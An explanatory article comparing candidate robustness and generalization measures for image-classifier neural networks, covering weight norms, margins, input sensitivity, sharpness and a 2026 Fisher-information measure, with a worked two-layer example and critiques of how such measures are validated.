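# Comparing candidate robustness measures for neural networks across many trained models

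## What robustness measures are meant to predict

A robustness measure is a number that researchers compute from a trained neural network, usually on its training data, to try to predict how the network will behave on new or altered inputs. Dozens of these measures exist, some derived from learning theory and others from observing what well-behaved networks have in common. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) tested more than 40 of them on over 10,000 networks, and other groups have since run large comparisons. Researchers usually train or collect many networks that differ in known ways, then check whether the measure ranks them in the same order as their observed behaviour does.

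### Classifiers, training and image sets

Most of the networks in these comparisons are image classifiers. A classifier takes the pixel values of a picture, computes one score per class through layers of simple arithmetic, and predicts the class with the highest score. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, often millions of them, are the network's weights.

Training sets the weights, starting from random values. Each step takes a small batch of labelled pictures, computes a loss that measures how badly the scores fit the correct labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This is repeated many thousands of times. The usual loss, cross-entropy, converts the scores to probabilities and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. The loss is about 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and about 2.30 when it is 0.1. The direction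 of each shift comes from the gradient, the list of slopes of the loss with respect to the weights. The same calculus gives the slopes with respect to the pixels, which attacks can use.

Hyperparameters are the choices a person makes before training starts, such as the number of pictures in a batch (batch size), the size of each weight update (learning rate), the number of layers in the network (depth) and the number of units in each layer (width). A training setting is one combination of architecture, data and hyperparameters. It does not include the seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained one network for handwritten digits five times, changing only the seeds behind the batches, the initial weights and the random switching-off of units during training. Four runs ended with a test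 error of 0.77% and the fifth with 0.83%. The difference is six digits in ten thousand, which is enough to reverse the order of two training settings whose test errors are equally close.

Test data are labelled pictures that play no part in training. The comparisons repeatedly use three image sets. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as airplane, cat and truck, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*, by Netzer, Wang and colleagues, introduces SVHN (Street View House Numbers), which contains digits cropped from street-level photographs to 32 by 32 pixels. It has 73,257 images for training, 26,032 for testing and 531,131 easier extras. ImageNet is larger and more varied. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual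 Recognition Challenge*, collected its photographs from Flickr and other search engines and had people label each with one of 1,000 categories. The ImageNet website lists 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images for the most used version. The organizers withhold the test labels, so researchers commonly report results on the validation images.

### The three outcomes

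An outcome is the observed behaviour against which researchers check a measure. The oldest is the generalization gap, which Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues write as

$$\text{gap}(f) = L(f) - \hat{L}(f),$$

where $L(f)$ is the probability that network $f$ misclassifies a new example from the same source as the training data, and $\hat{L}(f)$ is the share of training examples it misclassifies. Nobody knows $L(f)$ exactly, so the error on test data stands in for it. Suppose a network errs on 250 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images (0.5%) and on 1,200 of the 10,000 test images (12%). Its generalization gap is 11.5 percentage points, give or take about a third of a point because the test set is finite.

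A network with a small gap can still be inaccurate. One with 20% training error and 25% test error has a gap of only 5 points, yet it misclassifies about twice as many new images as the first network. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues avoided most of this ambiguity by training their networks until they fitted the training data almost perfectly, which makes the gap nearly equal to the test error. Some later work uses the robust generalization gap, which is test error minus training error when an attack has altered every input.

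Corrupted-data accuracy concerns pictures that have become worse in ordinary ways. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test sets. For ImageNet-C they applied 15 types of corruption, from the groups noise, blur, weather and digital effects, to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity, 75 versions in all. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. With $K$ corruption types and $S$ severities,

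$$A_{\text{corr}}(f) = \frac{1}{KS}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{accuracy of } f \text{ on corruption } c \text{ at severity } s.$$

If a network correctly classifies 80% of images with light fog, 60% with heavy fog, 70% with light noise, and 30% with heavy noise, its corrupted-data accuracy is the average of the four, 60%.

Hendrycks and Dietterich report error rather than accuracy. Some corruptions are harder than others (fog hides more of an object than a change of brightness does), so they divide a network's error on each corruption by the error of AlexNet, an older network. AlexNet therefore scores 100, and the newer ResNet-50 scores 76.7. Much of that improvement reflects better classification in general, since ResNet-50 misclassifies 23.9% of clean images and AlexNet 43.5%. After subtracting each network's clean error, they found hardly any change in relative robustness from AlexNet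 to the ResNets. A measure that tracks accuracy on corrupted data may therefore be tracking clean accuracy, unless the comparison takes clean accuracy into account.

For the third outcome, attack success rate, someone deliberately searches for a small change to each input that makes the network err. A budget limits the change. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defended networks, let every pixel value move by at most 8/255 of its range on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet, limits small enough that the correct label should stay the same. The attack success rate is

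$$\text{ASR}(f) = \frac{\text{inputs classified correctly at first and wrongly after the attack}}{\text{inputs classified correctly at first}}.$$

Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR}).$$

If a network correctly classifies 9,000 of 10,000 images and an attack turns 3,600 of those into errors, the attack's success rate is 40% and the network's robust accuracy is 54%. Networks can rank differently on these two outcomes. For a network with 90% clean accuracy and 45% robust accuracy, the success rate is 50%. For one with 60% clean accuracy and 36% robust accuracy, it is 40%, so the second network does better on success rate but worse on robust accuracy.

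### Three attacks

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel value by the full budget $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x L).$$

One explanation for the success of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. In a linear function of $n$ pixel values with weights of average magnitude $m$, shifting each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by $\varepsilon m n$. This change becomes large when $n$ is in the thousands, even if $\varepsilon$ is small. FGSM takes one step, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes it as designed to be fast rather than to find the smallest possible change.

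*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry et al., 2017) centres on projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses gradients to change an image in many small steps and brings it back within the perturbation budget after each one. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces AutoAttack, which combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, one that looks for the smallest successful change, and one that searches at random without using gradients. The model fails on an input if any of the four attacks succeeds.

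How robust a network appears depends on the attack. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist PGD and reported 87.3% accuracy on clean images, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20 steps. Among images the network classified correctly before the attack, these attacks succeeded on 36%, 43% and 48%. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on a CIFAR-10 network from that work, robust accuracy was 44.04%, three points below the figure originally reported. Of 49 defended networks, 13 lost more than ten points against their published figures, and a few fell from over 30% to about zero.

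Any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger one might succeed where it failed. Croce and Hein identify one way PGD can fail. If a network is very confident in its answer, the cross-entropy gradient with respect to the pixels can round to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in. A measure based on the size of that gradient would rate such a network as robust, and a weak attack would seem to confirm the rating, whether or not small harmful changes exist.

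### Reasons for wanting a measure

One reason to predict robustness instead of testing it is that the tests can take a lot of computation. Croce and colleagues note that computing robust accuracy under attack exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard (beyond any known efficient method) even for single-layer networks under the usual budgets. AutoAttack only approximates it, yet in Croce and Hein's configuration an image that withstands every attack takes 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 further queries. ImageNet-C requires 3.75 million classifications per network. A measure that is quick to compute would therefore help someone choosing among thousands of candidate architectures. This reason is weaker for the generalization gap, where the test is a single pass over the test images.

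For generalization, the stronger reason to predict rather than measure is that the network cannot learn from labelled pictures set aside for testing. *Fourier fractal dimension to predict the generalization of deep neural networks* (2026) says that good prediction would allow those pictures to be used for training, and adds that the held-out part may be biased anyway. It also mentions automated searches for architectures and hyperparameters as a use. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues' definition allows a measure to depend on the network, the training procedure and the training data, but says it "should not have access to a validation set".

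Researchers also hope that robustness measures will help explain why networks with far more weights than training images often do well on new images, which conventional learning theory does not account for satisfactorily. Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), who set out a public contest in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, expected a generally reliable measure to improve understanding of deep learning or point towards better generalization bounds, which are proven ceilings on test error. A tight bound would be useful where safety is at stake, but in 2019 almost all existing bounds were too loose to be informative for networks of practical size.

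Finally, a measure could become part of training. If low values of some quantity make networks behave better, one can add that quantity to the loss and let training reduce both. Mądry and colleagues do something similar with the outcome itself: they minimize the loss on attacked images,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\delta$ for a change within the budget. On CIFAR-10 that meant seven PGD steps for every batch, and a cheap measure that did the same work would save them. But adding a measure to the loss is a poor way to find out whether it matters, as Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues point out. The extra term can make the optimization harder, and ordinary training may already be holding the measure down without it, so a lack of improvement proves little.

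A measure used to screen architectures or avoid using a test set only has to correlate with the outcome among the networks in question. But if the measure is used to explain behaviour or improve it through training, it has to reflect a cause of the outcome, and correlation in a small experiment is weak evidence of that.

### The problem of a common cause

The best-known example concerns batch size. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) observed in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* that networks trained with large batches generalize worse than networks trained with small ones. They also found that large-batch training tends to end at sharp minima, where a slight change in the weights raises the loss steeply, while small-batch training tends to end at flat ones. Sharpness therefore seemed to predict the generalization gap well, and perhaps to cause it.

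Two accounts fit this observation equally well. Larger batches may lead to sharper minima, which in turn widen the gap, or they may cause both separately, so that sharpness itself has no effect. If only batch size varies, even perfect agreement between sharpness and the gap can't distinguish the two accounts. Batch size itself would have ranked the networks much as sharpness did, though nobody would offer it as an explanation. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) cites another observation from the same line of work, that small batches leave the weights farther from their starting point, so the distance travelled would also have given much the same ranking, but in reverse.

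With only a few networks, a measure can rank them correctly by chance. A measure unrelated to the outcome has a one in six chance of putting three networks in the correct order, so among forty such measures, we would expect six or seven to do so.

The remedy is to vary other hyperparameters as well. If sharpness still ranks networks correctly when they all share one batch size but differ in learning rate, batch size cannot be the common cause, though learning rate could be. Varying more hyperparameters rules out more of these possible causes but multiplies the number of networks to train. Five hyperparameters with four values each give 1,024 training settings, before any are repeated with new seeds. The variation must also resemble what occurs in practice. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues warn against comparing networks trained on different proportions of random labels, because conclusions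 from such artificial data may not carry over to typical networks.

Zhang and Louis report in *Position* (2025) that small changes to training that barely affect a network's performance, such as a different learning rate or variant of the training algorithm, can change whether a widely used measure rises or falls as the amount of training data grows. Two studies that differ only in learning rate could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the measure. Even results from a large population of networks can mislead if they are averaged. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) showed that a measure can have a respectable average score and still fail under some conditions.

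The large comparisons follow the same steps, whatever measures and outcomes they examine. Researchers first vary training hyperparameters that they expect to change the outcome. They train a network for each setting, or collect networks that others have trained, and decide when to stop training. Stopping all networks at the same training loss keeps a measure from predicting the outcome just by tracking that loss. They then compute every measure on every network and record the outcome on clean, corrupted or attacked test images. Finally, they score each measure by how well its ranking of the networks matches the ranking by outcome, most often with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from -1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

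## The candidate measures and how they are computed

Most candidate measures describe the size of the weights, the margin by which the network gets its answers right, the sensitivity of its outputs to the input, or the sharpness of the loss around the trained weights. Kim, Park and colleagues group them similarly in *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, but treat gradient norms as a separate family. Some measures need only the trained weights, while others also need labelled training images, the weights from before training, or an attack.

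A network small enough to compute by hand makes the formulas concrete:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

ReLU, the usual step between layers, replaces negative numbers with zero. Our example input is a picture of two pixels, $x = (3, 1)$, whose correct class is the first. The first layer turns it into $(6, 1)$, and the second turns that into the scores $(6, 3)$. The first score is higher, so the network classifies the picture correctly. It gives the correct class a probability of 0.953, and the cross-entropy loss is 0.049.

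### Weight norms

The simplest measure of size is the number of weights. It is the same for every network of one architecture, so it cannot distinguish networks that differ only in learning rate or batch size. Norms depend on the values of the weights, so they can differ between these networks. The Frobenius norm of a layer, $\|W\|_F$, is the square root of the sum of its squared weights. The spectral norm, $\|W\|_2$, is the largest factor by which the layer can multiply a vector's length. For $W_2$, the Frobenius norm is 3.16 and the spectral norm is 3.

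To get one number for a network with $d$ layers, researchers multiply the squared norms:

$$\prod_{i=1}^{d} \|W_i\|_2^2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \prod_{i=1}^{d} \|W_i\|_F^2 .$$

The example network has a spectral product of 4 × 9 = 36 and a Frobenius product of 5 × 10 = 50. The case for these products comes from learning theory. The spectral norms, multiplied together, limit how far the outputs can move when the input moves, and several proven bounds on test error contain such a product. The main terms of the bound that Jiang and colleagues turned into a measure are

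$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2} \prod_{i=1}^{d} \|W_i\|_2^2 \; \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\|W_j - W_j^0\|_F^2}{\|W_j\|_2^2},$$

where $W_j^0$ is layer $j$ before training and $\gamma$ is the output margin, explained below.

Products of norms depend heavily on depth. If every layer has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the squared norms is 256 for four layers and 65,536 for eight. Kim and colleagues found that the logarithm of the Frobenius product ran from roughly 50 to 100 for ResNet18 and from 140 to 200 for the larger WRN28-10. Jiang and colleagues also tried a version that multiplies the depth $d$ by the geometric mean of the squared spectral norms, $d\,(\prod_i \|W_i\|_2^2)^{1/d}$, which would be 16 for the four layers and 32 for the eight.

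The path norm takes account of how the layers connect. One squares every weight, feeds in an input of all ones, and adds up the outputs:

$$\sum_k f_{w^2}(\mathbf{1})[k].$$

This equals a sum over every route from an input to an output, where each route contributes the product of its squared weights. The example has two routes with nonzero weights, contributing $2^2 \cdot 1^2 = 4$ and $1^2 \cdot 3^2 = 9$, so its path norm is 13. A large weight that leads only to tiny ones adds little, which seems right because it has little effect on the output. But the calculation uses no pictures, so it includes routes that no real picture activates. Squaring also removes the signs, so two routes that cancel each other in the network both add to the total.

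Distance from initialization measures how far training moved the weights:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \|W_i - W_i^0\|_F^2 .$$

If both layers of the example started as the identity matrix (ones on the diagonal, zeros elsewhere), the distance is 5. The less the weights move, the smaller the set of functions that training could have reached, and a smaller set allows a tighter bound on test error. Computing the distance requires the starting weights, which people who publish trained networks seldom include. Measuring from zero instead removes this requirement and gives the sum of squared weights, which is 15 in the example.

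### Margins

The output margin of a labelled picture is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others:

$$\gamma(x) = f(x)[y] - \max_{j \neq y} f(x)[j].$$

In the example, the margin is 6 − 3 = 3. A negative margin would mean that the network misclassified the picture. Computing the margin takes one pass through the network per picture. A network that is only just right on its training pictures will plausibly be wrong on slightly different ones, so networks with wide margins should be more accurate on new data.

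Jiang and colleagues reduce thousands of margins to one number, $\gamma$, by taking the 10th percentile over the training set, the value that 90% of the pictures exceed. They don't use the minimum because it depends on a single picture, which may be mislabelled. They report $1/\gamma^2$ so that a high value predicts a large generalization gap. Kim and colleagues also compute this inverse margin, along with the average of the margins in the probabilities (0.905 for the example picture). They found that the two measures behave differently and attribute this to one being a percentile and the other an average.

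Output margins have an arbitrary scale. Multiplying the last layer by 10 changes scores of 6 and 3 to 60 and 30, which raises the margin from 3 to 30 but leaves every prediction the same.

The input-space margin avoids this. It is the smallest change to the picture that makes the network err:

$$\min \{\, \|\delta\| : \arg\max_j f(x+\delta)[j] \neq y \,\}.$$

Near the example picture, the classes tie along the line $2x_1 = 3x_2$, which is $3/\sqrt{13} = 0.83$ away. This distance is very close to the outcome we want to predict, since an attack can succeed only if its budget is at least that large. For a real network, nobody can compute the distance efficiently, and an attack gives only an upper bound on it, as with robust accuracy. A faster estimate divides the output margin by the length of the margin's gradient with respect to the pixels, as if the network were linear all the way to the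 boundary. This estimate is exact in the example.

Boundary thickness, which Kim and colleagues describe as an extension of the margin based on adversarial examples, looks at what happens on the way across. One draws a straight line from a picture $x$ to an adversarial version $x'$ and measures how much of it lies in the zone where the network is undecided:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\|x - x'\| \int_0^1 \mathbb{1}\{a < p_y(x_t) - p_j(x_t) < b\}\, dt\right], \qquad x_t = (1-t)x + t x'.$$

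Here $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, $p_j$ is the probability of the class the attack produces, and $a$ and $b$ are chosen limits. Suppose an attack moves the example picture to $(2.2, 1.8)$, which the network misclassifies. The line from the original picture to this point is 1.13 long. With limits of 0 and 0.75, the undecided zone covers 49% of the line, giving a thickness of 0.55. The argument for the measure is that when the boundary is thin, a small change can turn a confident right answer into a confident wrong one. The result depends on the attack, the limits and the scale of the outputs.

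### Sensitivity to the input

The input-gradient norm is the length of the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, $\|\nabla_x L\|$, averaged over images. It requires labels and one backward pass per image, which computes the same gradient that FGSM uses. FGSM changes each pixel by $\varepsilon$ and raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so a small gradient suggests that small changes to the image will raise the loss only slightly.

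In the example the gradient is 0.047 × (−2, 3), with length 0.17. For a budget of 0.1 per pixel it predicts a rise in loss of 0.024, and the true rise is 0.030. For a budget of 0.6 it predicts 0.14. The true rise is 0.64, and the picture has reached the boundary. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a picture. Its formula also shows why it shrinks for the very confident networks that can defeat PGD:

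$$\nabla_x L = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\big)\, \nabla_x f(x)[k].$$

As $p_y$ approaches 1, every factor in brackets approaches zero, however steeply the scores themselves change.

The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ contains the slope of every class score with respect to every pixel, and does not involve the probabilities. Its spectral norm is the largest factor by which the network magnifies a tiny change to the image $x$. In the example, the Jacobian is diagonal, with entries 2 and 3, so the norm is 3. Computing the full Jacobian requires no labels, but it takes one backward pass per class, or 10 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. Like the output margin, the norm grows tenfold when the last layer is multiplied by 10.

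A Lipschitz constant extends the same idea from a point to a region. It is a number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x') - f(x'')\| \leq L\, \|x' - x''\|$$

for all pairs of inputs in the region. A local constant covers a ball around one picture and a global one covers all inputs. The smallest valid local constant is the largest Jacobian norm anywhere in the ball. Kim and colleagues estimate local constants with PGD, and they count as a related measure the divergence between the network's output probabilities on a picture and on its attacked version.

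Computing the exact global constant of a ReLU network is NP-hard, but the product of the layers' spectral norms gives an upper bound, because ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs. This bound can be loose. In the example, it is 2 × 3 = 6, while the true constant is 3. The first layer stretches the first pixel most and the second layer stretches the other channel most, so no change to the picture is stretched by the maximum amount in both layers. Each additional layer can add another such mismatch.

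Dividing a margin by a Lipschitz constant gives a guarantee. If the input moves by $\delta$, the vector of scores moves by at most $L\|\delta\|$. The difference between two of its entries then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\,L\|\delta\|$. The correct class therefore stays ahead as long as

$$\|\delta\| < \frac{\gamma(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

The right-hand side is a certified radius, meaning that no attack of smaller length can succeed, whatever method produces it. If the constant is local, the radius cannot exceed that of the ball where the constant holds. For the example picture, the exact constant gives a radius of 0.71, compared with the true distance of 0.83, and the product of spectral norms gives only 0.35. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both the margin and the constant by 10, so the radius does not change.

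Overestimating the Lipschitz constant $L$ shortens the certified radius, while underestimating it makes the certificate invalid. Sampling gradients near an image tends to underestimate $L$, so the resulting radius may still help rank networks but isn't a guarantee. The meaning of a radius also depends on how distance is measured. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing all 3,072 pixel values by the usual 8/255 gives a Euclidean distance of 1.74. A certified radius of 0.71 would guarantee robustness to changes of only about 3/255 in every value.

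### Sharpness

Sharpness measures disturb the weights instead of the picture. The average version adds random noise to them, and the worst-case version looks for the most harmful disturbance $u$ up to some length $\rho$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\big[\hat{L}(w+u)\big] - \hat{L}(w), \qquad \max_{\|u\| \leq \rho} \hat{L}(w+u) - \hat{L}(w),$$

where $\hat{L}$ is now the training loss. Both need the training images.

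Test data produce a slightly different loss surface from training data. If the two surfaces are shifted copies of each other, weights at the bottom of a wide valley still have a low loss on the test surface, but weights in a narrow valley may not. A network that tolerates changes to its first-layer weights should also tolerate some changes to its input pictures. The first layer multiplies its weights by the pixel values, so it responds to a changed picture as it would to the original picture with suitably changed weights.

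Where training has brought the gradient close to zero, the rise in loss from a small disturbance to the weights depends on the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the worst-case rise for a disturbance of length $\rho$ is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\rho^2\lambda_{\max}$. We can find $\lambda_{\max}$ by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Hessian, without writing out the full table. Average and worst-case sharpness can differ greatly. Suppose a network has a million weights, with a curvature of 100 in one direction and none in any other. The worst disturbance of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while a random one of the same length raises it by 0.0000005 on average.

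Jiang and colleagues instead fix the amount of damage and measure how large a disturbance to the weights causes it. Let $\sigma$ be the largest amount of random noise that keeps the average training error at or below 10%. Let $\alpha$ be the largest limit on each weight's shift that keeps the error at or below 10% even for the worst combination of shifts. The measures are $1/\sigma^2$ and $1/\alpha^2$. They find $\sigma$ by binary search, averaging the accuracy over several random draws at each noise level. For $\alpha$, each trial also requires gradient steps that raise the loss, starting from randomly nudged weights because the gradient is so weak at a minimum. For the example network, with its single picture, the 10% limit means that the prediction must not change. It doesn't change as long as no weight shifts by more than 0.10, so $1/\alpha^2 = 100$.

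The theoretical backing is a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the average test error of a whole cloud of networks. Before training, one fixes a cloud of weights $P$, the prior. After training, one takes a cloud $Q$ around the trained weights. With probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the choice of $m$ training examples,

$$\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{test error}] \leq \mathbb{E}_{Q}[\text{training error}] + \sqrt{\frac{\text{KL}(Q\|P) + \log(m/\delta)}{2(m-1)}},$$

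where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, says how much two distributions differ. If both are Gaussian clouds of width $\sigma$, around the trained weights $w$ and the starting weights $w^0$, it equals $\|w - w^0\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$. A flat minimum permits a large $\sigma$, which lowers this term. The corresponding measure is

$$\frac{\|w - w^0\|^2}{4\sigma^2} + \log\frac{m}{\delta} + 10,$$

and the 10 pays for having searched through up to 20,000 values of $\sigma$. The bound applies to the noisy networks in the cloud, so it says nothing certain about the one network that someone wants to use.

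Adaptive sharpness, which Jiang and colleagues call magnitude-aware, limits each disturbance in proportion to the weight, since a shift of 0.1 is trivial for a weight of 20 but can reverse the sign of a weight of 0.05. The limit is $|u_i| \leq \alpha'|w_i|$, plus a constant of 0.001. The measure is $1/\alpha'^2$, which they describe as very close to what Keskar and colleagues proposed. Without the small constant, the example network tolerates relative changes of up to 17% in every weight, which gives $1/\alpha'^2 = 34$.

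### Rescaling the example network

If we multiply the first layer by 10 and divide the second by 10, the picture $(3, 1)$ becomes $(60, 10)$ after the first layer, and the scores are still $(6, 3)$. The network computes the same function as before, because ReLU(10z) = 10 ReLU(z). The table gives each measure before and after this rescaling, and also for a network in which only the second layer is multiplied by 10. That network makes the same predictions as the original but with far more confidence.

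| Measure | Original | Layer 1 × 10, layer 2 ÷ 10 | Layer 2 × 10 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of squared spectral norms | 36 | 36 | 3,600 |
| Product of squared Frobenius norms | 50 | 50 | 5,000 |
| Path norm | 13 | 13 | 1,300 |
| Sum of squared weights | 15 | 500 | 1,005 |
| Squared distance from initialization | 5 | 443 | 923 |
| Output margin | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Input-space margin | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
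| Boundary thickness | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.055 |
| Input-gradient norm | 0.17 | 0.17 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| Jacobian norm | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| Certified radius, exact constant | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 7.8 | 334 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Worst-case flatness, $1/\alpha^2$ | 100 | 2,228 | 34 |
| Adaptive version, $1/\alpha'^2$ | 34 | 34 | 34 |

Rescaling the layers does not change any measure that depends only on the network's function. It also leaves the products and the path norm unchanged, because the factors of 10 cancel. It does change the sum of squared weights, the distance from initialization and ordinary sharpness. Changing a single weight shows why sharpness rises. In the original network, lowering the top-left weight of the second layer by 0.2 takes it from 1 to 0.8. The first score drops from 6 to 4.8, and the answer is still right. In the rescaled network, the same change takes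 the weight from 0.1 to −0.1, and the score drops from 6 to −6. Lowering the weight by 20% instead would reduce the score to 4.8 in both networks.

With a factor of 1,000 instead of 10, the Hessian eigenvalue would exceed three million. Rescaling layers can therefore make a ReLU network almost arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions, so ordinary sharpness cannot by itself determine how well a network generalizes. It could still be a useful predictor, because ordinary training does not multiply layers by arbitrary factors, and among networks from similar training runs, sharpness may vary with something that does affect generalization.

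Batch normalization, a step that standardizes the values passing between layers, is one common source of arbitrary scale in real networks because it cancels any factor in the weights just before it. Jiang and colleagues used it in all their networks and merged it into the neighbouring weights before computing any measure, citing how easily such rescaling can manipulate sharpness. Merging fixes the scale that batch normalization leaves free, but the exchange in the table would still be possible afterwards.

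The last column shows a separate problem. Networks trained for longer, or to a lower loss, tend to have larger scores. The output margin, the input gradient and the Hessian eigenvalue then make them look more robust, and the Jacobian and the products of norms make them look less robust, even though the distance to the boundary may not have changed. Dividing by the margin corrects for this in some cases. For example, the path norm over the squared margin is 1.44 in all three columns. A measure can pass both tests without predicting anything, and one that fails may still predict well among networks with similar training.

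### The Fisher-information measure of 2026

A measure from June 2026 combines the Jacobian with the network's confidence. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the output probabilities for a picture and for a slightly changed copy. For a small change $\delta$ it is approximately $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{T} F(x)\,\delta$, where

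$$F(x) = \sum_k p_k \, \nabla_x \log p_k \, (\nabla_x \log p_k)^{T}$$

is the Fisher information matrix with respect to the input. (The Fisher–Rao norm among Jiang and colleagues' measures uses gradients with respect to the weights.) The largest eigenvalue, $\|F(x)\|_2$, shows how strongly the probabilities respond to the most damaging small change of a given length. Two measures follow from it:

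$$R_{\text{norm}} = \text{mean of } \|F(x)\|_2, \qquad R_{\text{spec}} = \text{mean of } \frac{1}{\|F(x)\|_2}.$$

A robust network should have a low $R_{\text{norm}}$ and a high $R_{\text{spec}}$. Neither needs labels or an attack.

Zhang and colleagues enlarged their images to 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour channels, $F$ then has more than 22 billion entries, but its rank is at most the number of classes, so with ten classes a 10-by-10 matrix has the same largest eigenvalue. They also give a version for networks whose gradients are unavailable, which estimates slopes from the outputs at nearby inputs. On ResNet18, this version ranked two datasets in the same order as the full calculation, but its values were about 230 and 1,060 times too small, because random directions among so many pixels almost never line up with the worst one.

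The measure has an upper bound in terms of the Jacobian:

$$\|F(x)\|_2 \leq 2 \max_k p_k(1-p_k)\, \|J_f(x)\|_2^2 .$$

The example network has $\|F\|_2 = 0.59$ and a bound of 0.81. The paper's main text omits a factor of 2 that its appendix includes; without it, the bound would be 0.41, which is false. The exchange between layers does not change the measure, because the measure depends only on the network's function. But the factor $p_k(1-p_k)$ approaches zero as the network becomes more confident. Multiplying the last layer by 10 reduces $\|F\|_2$ to about $10^{-10}$ and increases its reciprocal to billions without moving the boundary.

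Zhang and colleagues also connect the measure to randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and certifies a radius from how often the two most common answers occur. With noise of width $\sigma$, they derive

$$\mathbb{E}[r] \leq \frac{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma^2}{4}\sqrt{\|F(x)\|_2}.$$

This is an upper bound on the radius, so it certifies nothing. The bound is also lower for networks that score as more robust on the measure, when it should be higher. The derivation also replaces the frequencies of two competing answers with the probability of one class before and after the noise is added, which is a different quantity.

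The experiments are small. The main comparison covers four networks on CIFAR-10: DenseNet121, ResNet18, VGG16 and the transformer ViT-B-16. All four were adversarially trained against the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack, which looks for the smallest change to an image that causes an error. The measures and attacks used samples of 500 images.

| Network | $R_{\text{norm}}$ | $R_{\text{spec}}$ | CW success rate | PGD success rate |
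|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 54.6% | 94.8% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 14.3% | 56.0% |

$R_{\text{spec}}$ orders the networks exactly as the CW attack does, which an unrelated measure would do by chance one time in 24. $R_{\text{norm}}$ ranks ViT-B-16 above ResNet18, while both attacks rank it below. The two versions can conflict because an average of reciprocals depends mostly on the pictures with the smallest $\|F\|_2$. For VGG16, the reciprocal of the average is about 11 and the average of the reciprocals is nearly 98,000, so a minority of pictures on which the network barely responds must account for almost all of the second figure. In a further comparison on CIFAR-10, VGG16 has the lowest $R_{\text{spec}}$ of the four architectures, 1.04, and ViT-B-16 has the highest, 11.44.

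Adversarial training lowered the $R_{\text{norm}}$ of a ResNet18 by 66% and the success rate of the CW attack by 68%. The deeper ResNet34 had a lower $R_{\text{spec}}$ than ResNet18. Across individual images in CIFAR-10, $1/\|F\|_2$ had a correlation of 0.84 to 0.90 with a measure based on the Lipschitz constant, which Zhang and colleagues approximate by the gradient at the image. $1/\|F\|_2$ is meant to add information to the gradient, but this high correlation suggests it may add little.

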